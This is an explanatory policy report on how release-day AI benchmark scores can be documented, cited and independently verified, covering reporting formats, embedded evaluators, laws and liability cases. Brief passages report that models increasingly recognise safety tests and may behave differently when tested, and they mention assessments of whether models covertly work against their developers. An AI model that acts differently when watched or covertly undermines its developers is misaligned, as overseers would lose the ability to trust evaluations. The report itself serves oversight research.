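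The decision came amid a Korean dispute over "benchmaxxing", which in this case means choosing training data and methods to raise benchmark scores instead of making the model better in general. 서's article does not establish that Motif did this. In the American argument about GPT-6 Astra, critics used the same word for rerunning a test and keeping the best result.

Artificial Analysis, not the company, measured Motif's score. Independent measurement guards against a developer misreporting its results, but it does much less to stop a developer from training for the test, particularly if the questions are public. The second round probably used a version of the index from before 4 September 2026, when Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private tests to 40%. If so, public tests made up about 80% of the score.

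The elimination may have happened because other parts of the evaluation revealed weaknesses that the index had missed, in which case the government was right to use more than one measure. Or officials may have set aside their most independent evidence in favour of more subjective judgements. Readers would need the weights and the entrants' scores on every part of the assessment to tell which explanation is right.

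After Astra tied with its predecessor on the index, some people called for a review of the method for the third round. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, told 서 that a gap between benchmarks and practical usefulness is unavoidable, and warned against relying too heavily on benchmarks.

The index also keeps changing. If the organisers use the newest version in each round, they can't tell from the scores whether an entrant has improved since the last one. They could avoid this by fixing a version in advance and having all the models tested on it at about the same time. But entrants could then train for that version, unless most of its questions are private.

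### The claims for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of what it described as a leap in the model's ability to hack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. The decision may have been prudent, but it also meant that most outsiders could not test Anthropic's claim.

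Independent evidence arrived slowly. METR's time-horizon measurements in May were unreliable for such a capable model, and time horizons do not measure hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

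The April alarm was partly right, and officials had good reason to want to know which part. A model that is good at exploiting flaws makes every known but unrepaired flaw more dangerous, and the natural response is to install security updates faster. But if a model is good at finding flaws, it threatens software that nobody knows to be faulty, and updates can't help until somebody finds the problem. For the first two months, a government with only Anthropic's statements and other public evidence could not easily have told which situation it faced.

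A government with its own testers is better placed to assess a developer's claims. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on evaluations the institute has run since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety. The institute published it before Mythos Preview existed, so it does not cover that model. But officials can still compare a developer's claim of a large advance with the institute's own results for earlier models.

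The United States went much further in June and placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Whatever evidence the government used, little of it can have come from published independent tests of Mythos 5, because Anthropic had released that model only to trusted partners.

### Acting before the checks are in

The argument for acting on a developer's early figures is that waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. But a government that acts too early may commit itself to measures that don't work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Developers face it too. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

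*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor under the motto "trust but verify", argues that policy should draw on modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial tests as well as on harms that have already happened. One reason it gives is that no rigorous science of AI evaluation exists yet. Officials who insisted on the standard of proof that medicine gets from randomised trials might never act.

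A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence can be and still justify action. Let p be the probability that a developer's claim of a dangerous ability is true, L the harm from waiting if it is true, and C the cost of an unnecessary precaution if it is false. Assume that the precaution works and costs little compared with the harm it prevents. Acting is then the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + L)

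If ignoring a true claim would do ten times as much harm as acting on a false one, officials should act when the claim has more than a 9% chance of being true. If the two harms are equal, the claim has to be more likely true than false. An unverified figure can therefore be good enough for a temporary limit on access but not nearly good enough for a permanent law.

Critics can reply that officials know none of these quantities. A score without an error bar or a description of the test gives them little basis for estimating p. The developer also chose which abilities to announce, and may benefit if its model sounds powerful. C may be larger than it looks, because temporary measures can become permanent. Bommasani and colleagues stress that early policy choices shape what is possible later. They use this to argue for thinking ahead, but it is equally a reason not to base a lasting rule on a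 number from launch day.

The reply is convincing against permanent measures but weaker against temporary ones, since officials can set an expiry date and look at the independent results before renewing them. The South Korean competition is different because choosing between model developers is not an emergency, and a few more weeks of testing would have done little harm compared with the risk of backing the wrong company.

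Early figures can also understate a danger, as Meta's did for its models' hacking abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend heavily on the prompts and examples used, which makes it hard to prove that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. They add that models have become better at telling a test from real use. A developer's unverified high score for a dangerous ability can therefore justify an easy precaution, but a low score is a poor reason to lift one.

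## What reporting rules would make an early figure checkable?

To check a release-day score, an outsider has to know who ran which model on which questions, and with what settings. Developers often leave some of this out. They also change scores without notice, copy rivals' scores from other documents and claim abilities that their tests didn't measure. Researchers and officials have proposed remedies for each problem. Most take little effort, but few developers have adopted them, and outsiders still couldn't check some scores even with perfect documentation.

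### A full record for each score

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard file format that stores a test score together with the conditions of the test. Each file lists the model, the harness, the metric, who ran the test and their relation to the developer. It can also include the settings, an error bar and the individual questions and answers. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has two published MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, because the testers used different harnesses. The project's public database lists both scores, each with its harness.

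Only the basics are compulsory. A contributor can enter "unknown" for the harness version and leave out the settings, the error bar and the date of the test. This lets volunteers add old results that would fail a stricter standard, but a file can also pass the automatic check without the details needed to repeat the test. Averaged across the 31 source formats in the database, only 23% of results included the temperature, which sets how random the answers are, and only 27% included the name of the service that ran the model.

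Evaluation Cards, the format from Reuel and colleagues, combines these files with descriptions of the benchmarks. It traces a headline such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" through five levels: the family of tests (MATH), the collection that includes the score (Artificial Analysis), the benchmark (MATH-500), the part of the benchmark (advanced mathematics) and the metric (accuracy). Readers can then see that the headline depends on one site's result for one version of the test.

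The path has no level for settings, though. Elsewhere in the paper, Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 is 98.9%, not 99.4%. Different effort settings could explain the gap, but a reader can't tell from the path.

The cards also carry a warning if a score lacks the details needed to repeat it, if the benchmark is poorly documented, if only the developer has reported a result, or if published scores disagree. Specialists see the names of the missing fields, while other readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

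The paper includes one real record, from the software company Writer's test of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond. The table shows what Writer filled in and what it left out.

| Item | What Writer recorded | What Writer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Writer, as a third party | – |
| Date of the test | 18 April 2026 | – |
| Model | Kimi-K2-Thinking, run with the SGLang software | – |
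| Harness | wasp, version 0.3.0 | – |
| Questions | GPQA Diamond, from a copy on the site Hugging Face | Number of questions |
| Metric | Accuracy from 0 to 1, higher is better | – |
| Score | 0.8434 | Error bar |
| Settings | Nothing | Temperature, maximum answer length, prompt, number of attempts |

A careful reader can infer some of the missing details. The unrounded score equals exactly 167 correct answers out of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, so Writer probably asked each question once. If so, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points.

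The maximum answer length is more important to report, because Kimi K2 Thinking reasons at length before it answers and a low limit would cut it off. The model failed 31 questions, but the record doesn't show how many it answered incorrectly and how many it never finished. Writer also took the questions from a copy of the dataset rather than the makers' repository, so anyone repeating the test should first confirm that the two match.

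### Scores on the model's own page

The model-hosting company Hugging Face launched a related scheme in February 2026. Under *Community Evals* (2026), a model's scores are stored in files in its repository and appear on both the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. Anyone can propose a score for any model, but EvalEval notes that the model's author can reject or hide it. A developer could therefore keep an unflattering outside score off its own page.

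Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* requires only the dataset, the task and the value, which is even less than Every Eval Ever requires. The score becomes checkable when a contributor adds the optional link to the full Every Eval Ever record.

Readers should also be careful with "verified", which means different things on different sites. On Hugging Face, a verified badge means that the test ran on the company's own computing service with a known harness, which is good protection against an invented number. On the Evaluation Cards site, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, the mark means that the data came from the organisation's official account, so a developer's own untested claim could carry it. Neither mark means that a second party has repeated the test.

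### Dated notes for changed scores

Anthropic's dated list of changes to its Claude Opus 4.6 system card is a good example of how to announce revisions. A useful note gives the date, the old value, the new value and the reason. Three such notes in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement would have covered the changes to Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4. Readers who had copied the score would have known which version they had, and OpenAI would have had to explain each change to a rival's score.

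Batzner and colleagues go further and forbid any edits to an accepted record. A correction becomes a new record, and the old and new records link to each other. Contributors can retract their own faulty results, but these stay visible with a short explanation so that people can still reproduce analyses that used them. If a developer disputes a result, the maintainers mark it as disputed without ruling on who is right.

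These rules would have helped with METR's time horizon for Opus 4.6, which changed while its label stayed the same. But they are mostly untested, because nobody had disputed a record when the paper came out. The database also holds only what people submit, so a score that is online for three hours may never enter it. In that case, only an archived copy of the page can show that the score existed.

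### Labels for copied comparisons

Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for reports on new models. The third is that developers should rerun the rival models in their comparison tables under one setup and state which scores they copied. Two other rules also help outsiders check a result. One is that developers should report more than one training run or say that there was only one. The other is that they should make the model available for outside tests and report any that have been done. The remaining rules mostly concern how the model was built and which of its parts are new.

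Türkoğlu could measure compliance with five of the rules. Of the 40 reports in the sample, 24 met none of them, and no report met more than three. The report on OLMoE, an open research model, met the rule on comparisons because its developers ran all the evaluations themselves. It still didn't state the number of training runs or include an outside test.

Labelling copied scores takes almost no work. A letter in each cell could show whether the score came from the rival's documents, from a leaderboard or from the developer's own rerun. OpenAI's footnotes for Astra already contain much of this information, but a reader has to match them to the table.

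Rerunning the rivals is more expensive. If each test cost $2,200, as Humanity's Last Exam did for Claude Fable 5, running four rivals on 40 benchmarks would cost about $350,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a university laboratory could not. Since a rerun may not bring out a rival's best performance, the safest table would show both the rerun score and the score published by the rival's developer. Readers could then see from a large gap between the two that the setup affects the result.

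### Does the claim match the test?

Even a perfectly documented score can be used to support a false claim. The policy brief from Stanford HAI gives officials a method for catching this. They first decide whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or an abstract quality, such as intelligence. They then write the claim out in full and use five questions about validity to check whether the evidence supports it.

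The brief quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude demonstrates "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". Suppose the evidence is a high score on GPQA, which some developers have used to support such claims. Reasoning is an abstract quality, and the full claim is that the model can reason like a graduate student in any field.

| Question | Answer for GPQA |
|---|---|
| Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | No. It has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. |
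| Do its results agree with an accepted standard? | Unknown without a comparison, for instance with real graduate exams. |
| Does it measure the quality itself? | Only partly. Knowledge or skill at multiple-choice tests can also produce a right answer. |
| Do the results carry over to other settings? | Unknown without tests outside science, such as logic puzzles or philosophy. |
| What happens if people act on the claim? | They may trust the model with scientific decisions that nobody has tested it on. |

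The evidence supports the narrower claim that the model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences. That is still impressive, since experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly.

The method depends on judgement. Stanford HAI calls its own ratings of GPQA subjective, and another reader might be stricter or more generous. But the method needs no technical data, so an official can use it on release day. It would have raised doubts about Astra's "hallucination rate", because that label is broader than what the test probably measured.

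The brief also proposes requiring the developer of an AI system to state which claims its tests support, and why, before anyone deploys the system in a critical area such as healthcare.

### What the official guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance for people who run benchmarks, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Reuel and colleagues mistakenly list it under the title of another draft, AI 800-1, "Managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models".

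In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy alone is not enough and urged NIST to make reliability a separate goal of evaluation.

No final version of AI 800-2 seems to have appeared, so anyone citing it should call it a draft. In November, the same NIST centre asked for comments on a different draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

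Other governments are already building on it. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators that still linked to the January draft. The guide recommends grading all models the same way but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Under the guide, evaluators who adjust a test between runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

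That last rule would be valuable in release materials. OpenAI published Astra's best score at any effort setting, and readers could see from a log of the runs how many settings the company had tried and how much the scores varied. But the guide is for outside evaluators, not developers, and it leaves how to interpret results and the special problems of testing AI agents to other documents.

### How to cite a release-day figure

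Until developers publish such records, writers have to collect the conditions themselves. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* recommends treating a company's score as "a claim, not an audited fact". For an article or policy paper, the following steps are usually enough:

1. Save a copy of the page and note the date and time.
2. Find out who ran the test, which may be in a footnote, and name them.
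3. Write down the exact model, the harness, the effort setting, any tools, and whether another model answered questions that this one refused.
4. Find the number of questions, *n*. If the model tried each question once, the 95% margin of error is at most about 100/√*n* points, or 10 points for 100 questions.
5. Look for an independent score for the same model and the same version of the test. If there isn't one, tell the reader.
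6. Describe what the model had to do instead of repeating the developer's name for the ability.
7. Check the page again just before publication.

A policy paper could then say: "OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, at its best effort setting. Anthropic reported 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. The gap is small enough to be chance. These figures are as of 4 September 2026." Within a week, the writer could have added that Artificial Analysis measured 59% for Astra.

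A news story may have room only for "OpenAI says" and the name of the test.

Writers who use a database such as Evaluation Cards should also give the date of the version they consulted. If the database has no safety results for a model, they can say so, but they shouldn't treat the gap as a low score or as evidence that the model is safe.

### Who follows these rules, and at what cost?

The companies behind the most quoted scores have barely contributed to the shared database, Every Eval Ever. In May 2026, Google DeepMind was the source of 108 of its roughly 228,000 test runs, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 27 sources listed. 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website for research papers. The companies' scores can still reach the database through other sites, but usually without the settings that only the developer knows.

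Cost is a poor reason not to document tests. Batzner and colleagues provide software that automatically converts logs from three widely used harnesses, so a developer that has kept its logs needs little extra work. Repeating tests costs far more than documenting them. The team estimates that rerunning about 230,000 results in the database would cost $221,000 at mid-range prices, or 96 cents each. This estimate is much too low for frontier models because it assumes short answers and leaves out agents.

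The greater drawback for a developer may be commercial. A full description of a harness can help competitors, and a score labelled "single run, own harness" looks weaker than the same score without a label. Türkoğlu acknowledges this effect of honest labels, and also that the study offers no evidence that its rules would improve reports.

A developer can also follow every rule and still mislead, by publishing perfect records for only the tests its model won. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present good documentation as proof of a good evaluation, and give no grades for that reason. A company can still advertise its completeness score.

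The best protection against selective reporting is a public list of planned tests, dated before the developer sees any results. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the database.

### When full disclosure is not enough

Results can be hard to reproduce even when the model and the test are public. Batzner and colleagues reran three open models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford testing project, and compared the individual scores with the official ones. On a test of matching product listings, they and HELM had both used 1,000 examples, the same instructions and the same random seed, but none of the examples were the same. An update to a common data-processing library had changed the order of the rows from which the testing software drew its sample.

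On a reasoning test, Pythia-6.9B's official answers were all blank. Each had begun with a line break, which the harness treated as the end of the answer, so the model scored zero. In the rerun it produced real answers and got some of them right. Scores alone would have shown that the results differed but not why, so the researchers could find these faults only because HELM had published the individual questions and answers.

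Publishing individual answers would also make closed models easier to check. Outsiders couldn't rerun the model, but they could regrade its answers and look for refusals or answers that were cut off. This doesn't work for held-out questions, which have to stay private.

Outsiders could not reproduce some scores even if the developer documented every setting. For example, they could not repeat the test behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench, even with full documentation from OpenAI, because they have access to neither the test nor the model at the setting used.

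## Which institutions could verify the figures, and with what powers?

No institution has everything it needs to check a release-day score. Private evaluators publish within days but can't make a developer correct anything. Government institutes, and the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, see some models before release, but they mostly study dangers and depend on the developer's consent. The European Commission can demand access and impose fines, but no rule requires it to publish scores. Consumer-protection agencies and courts can act against a false claim, but they usually do so long after a newer model has come out.

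### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, shifting its emphasis towards crime and national security. No statute entitles it to see a model, so it relies on agreements with developers.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and asked it to assess the capabilities of American and foreign AI systems, as well as risks to national security. Ordinary capability scores are therefore within CAISI's mandate,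 but it too works through voluntary agreements.

The two institutes don't get models for long. According to Chen's list of testing times, CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points. In February 2026, CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.6, and the UK institute had three working days. Chen took these details from Anthropic's system cards. Unless an institute publishes its own account, the tested company decides how much the public learns about the test.

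The institutes use this early access mainly to look for dangerous abilities, as the UK institute did with Claude Fable 5.2, and not to check the developer's benchmark table.

CAISI has shown that an official body can also publish ordinary scores for named models. On 30 September 2025 NIST released *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering science, mathematics, software engineering and security. The results came out about six weeks after the August release of V3.1, the newest DeepSeek model in the comparison. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download the models' weights.

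### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same shortly afterwards. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

Six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but it decides what information falls within them. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

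METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), completed that month, gives some idea of how redaction works in practice. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, on the grounds that it could help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and that much of the support for them is missing, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

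Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR analysed Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic might have understated its earlier scores, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An outsider with only the published tables would have had little chance of testing either explanation.

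METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An earlier review came closer to producing a correction. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to revise the public report along the lines of the update. METR had no power to require the revision and could only promise to publish again if other changes in the revised report affected its opinion.

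OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends), safeguards and monitoring. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models) and the nonprofit Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

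The terms vary, as the table shows. Most details on Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and those on Transluce from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two projects and Apollo's publication terms.

| Evaluator and host | Time | Subject | Known limits on publication |
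|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic decides what falls within the agreed redaction categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to use what employees tell it. |
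| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| METR at OpenAI | No end date announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems | OpenAI may redact and request delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No end date announced | Model internals during training | OpenAI may redact and request delays. The reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. |

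Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce may disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce gives its complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can also take disputes to that committee. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

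In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. However, the test-run logs would matter more than Slack for checking a benchmark score.

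Contracts for ordinary pre-release testing can restrict publication even more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One excerpt requires OpenAI's written approval before a tester publishes anything and treats the outputs of "non-public models" as confidential. That term covers any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date.

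If an evaluator tests a late checkpoint a week before launch and OpenAI then releases a slightly different one, the tested checkpoint is still non-public on launch day, so the results remain confidential. Another excerpt exempts the results of non-commercial research on the released version from confidentiality. An evaluator who tests early may therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish, but might avoid this by waiting for the public version.

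None of the embedded projects has the job of checking a launch table, although benchmark scores would be among the easiest company claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims about it that anyone could cleanly verify. A score of 57.9% on 66 named tasks is much closer to such a claim.

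Models may also behave differently when they recognise a safety test. In a study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, listed in METR's *Notes*, AI agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. The study found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake. A good result on an alignment test is therefore hard to interpret, even if the evaluator has full access.

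### What the laws and the White House accord require

Lawmakers wrote disclosure rules for frontier AI mostly to prevent catastrophes. The rules cover capability scores only when those scores support a claim about risk.

| Rule | Main duty | Outside check | Does it reach ordinary capability scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Large developers disclose how far third parties took part in risk assessments, but need no audit | Only as evidence about catastrophic risk |
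| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety information and report serious incidents within 72 hours | A state office oversees developers | Only as evidence about catastrophic risk |
| EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act | Assess systemic risks and report on them to the Commission's AI Office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can also test models | Partly, through documents that the public doesn't see |
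| White House accord | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | The auditors | Apparently not |

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A company that knowingly published a low hacking score to make its model look safe could break this rule, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The rule does not cover inflated scores for ordinary coding. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

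The European Union has the strongest powers. Developers can follow its voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Under the act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include supplying incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request.

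For models that pose a systemic risk, the technical documentation must include evaluation results. The AI Office could therefore compare a company's private figures with its announcement and ask about any differences. But the Commission can test models only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, not to settle who leads a coding benchmark. Confidentiality rules also limit what it can publish.

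Under the White House accord, companies voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to the December deadline: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, and finds this plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company can keep its pledge without any auditor looking at its benchmark table.

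### Liability for a false score

General laws against deceptive advertising already cover false performance figures, whether or not they concern safety. In the United States, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before advertising it.

In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this rule to an accuracy score. Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. Workado accepted an order that bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence.

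A 2024 Texas settlement bears even more directly on launch-day figures. Pieces Technologies, which sold AI tools to hospitals, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing, but agreed that whenever it advertised such a measure, it would either define the measure and explain how it was calculated or hire an independent auditor. If OpenAI had been under a similar condition, readers would have known what Astra's "hallucination rate" measured.

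Benchmarks for computer chips have led to lawsuits too. Buyers of computers with Intel's Pentium 4 alleged that the company had manipulated benchmarks to make the chip look faster than its rivals. Intel denied it but settled in 2014, 14 years after the chip went on sale, by offering $15 to each eligible buyer.

Securities law applies when a company uses a false claim to attract investors. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed its purchases. They alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that human workers completed the purchases. Nate was a private company, so these rules also apply to developers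 whose shares aren't publicly traded.

These cases show that a precise figure can create liability, but they involved large gaps or invented abilities. A frontier developer's score is usually true under some harness and effort setting. If a footnote discloses those conditions, a regulator will have trouble proving deception. A gap of a few points may also be due to chance. Acting against a company that publishes only its model's best results is even harder, because each number is accurate. The regulator would have to show that the whole table misled buyers about something that mattered to them.

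A rival may have a better case under the US Lanham Act, which allows companies to sue competitors over false advertising. When an advertisement claims that tests prove a product superior, the rival can win by showing that the tests don't support the claim, without proving that its own product is better. If a competitor understated a developer's score, the developer would have its own test records as evidence. But it might hesitate to sue if its own comparison tables had similar weaknesses.

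### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Access to the model | Independence | Speed | Right to publish | Power to compel a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluators | Public version, sometimes early access | Varies; some have developers as customers | Hours to weeks | Broad after release | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Early, by agreement | Government body, but needs developers' goodwill | Days of testing before release | Depends on the agreement | None |
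| CAISI | Early, by agreement; open weights without it | Government body with an interest in American industry | About six weeks for DeepSeek | Depends on the agreement for closed models | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Takes no payment, but has social ties | Eleven weeks for one assessment | Yes, after redactions | None |
| OpenAI's assessors | Selected models and records | OpenAI controls access | Weeks to months | Yes, after redactions and possible delays | None, though Transluce can complain to a board committee |
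| European Commission | Can demand it | Public authority | No duty to act within days | Confidentiality rules apply | Orders and fines for breaches of the AI Act |
| FTC, SEC and state attorneys general | Can demand records in an investigation | Public authorities | Months or years | Complaints and orders are usually public | Yes, if a claim is unlawful |

The evaluators with the deepest access tend to have the least freedom to publish, because developers share confidential material on condition that they can protect it. Verifying ordinary scores mostly doesn't require this trade-off, since an evaluator needs the final model and a description of the test, not the company's training methods. A developer that tests its model the way customers use it has little confidential information about the testing to protect.

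Private evaluators are best placed to publish a first independent score, and a public authority is best placed to deal with a developer that refuses to correct a false score. The two still need to be linked.

### Objections to official verification

Some of the official timetables are far too long for a launch. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days, and AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, suggests the same minimum for substantially new systems. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. If developers had to wait for such checks before publishing any score, customers would learn less in the meantime.

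Verification doesn't have to delay publication, because the developer can publish on the usual day and mark each score as unchecked until an outside result arrives. An evaluator as fast as Vals AI could remove the mark from quick tests within about a day, but it would have to stay for weeks on tests that need expert grading or take models many hours.

Cost is a weaker objection. If a verifier ran ten tests on each model, three times each, at the $2,200 per run that Humanity's Last Exam cost for Claude Fable 5, it would spend $66,000 per model. Testing all 139 releases that Baack and colleagues counted in 2025 would cost about $9 million. Salaries would add to this, and agentic tests can cost ten times as much per run. For comparison, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least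 $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, which averages at least $400 million a year combined.

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It also holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. A large joint investment with one evaluator is hard to reconcile with that principle if the evaluator's income depends on Anthropic. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

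Official tests could also leak through the developer's servers, as private ones can. Zero-retention agreements help, but the verifier has to trust the developer to honour them, and developers don't always offer them. Using each question only once per developer is more reliable. With a pool of 2,000 questions, a verifier could draw 400 at random for each release and test five models from the same company without repeating any. At a true success rate of 80%, the standard error of each score would be 2 points. But somebody has to keep writing good questions, which is slow and expensive for research-level subjects.

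The most serious objection is that the tested company could capture the evaluator. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job, and notes that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR.

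METR can partly answer doubts about its independence. It is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. It also published its disagreement about the warning threshold and revealed how much evidence Anthropic had redacted, which a fully captured evaluator probably wouldn't do. But good conduct doesn't give an evaluator authority. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks, whose authority is backed by law.

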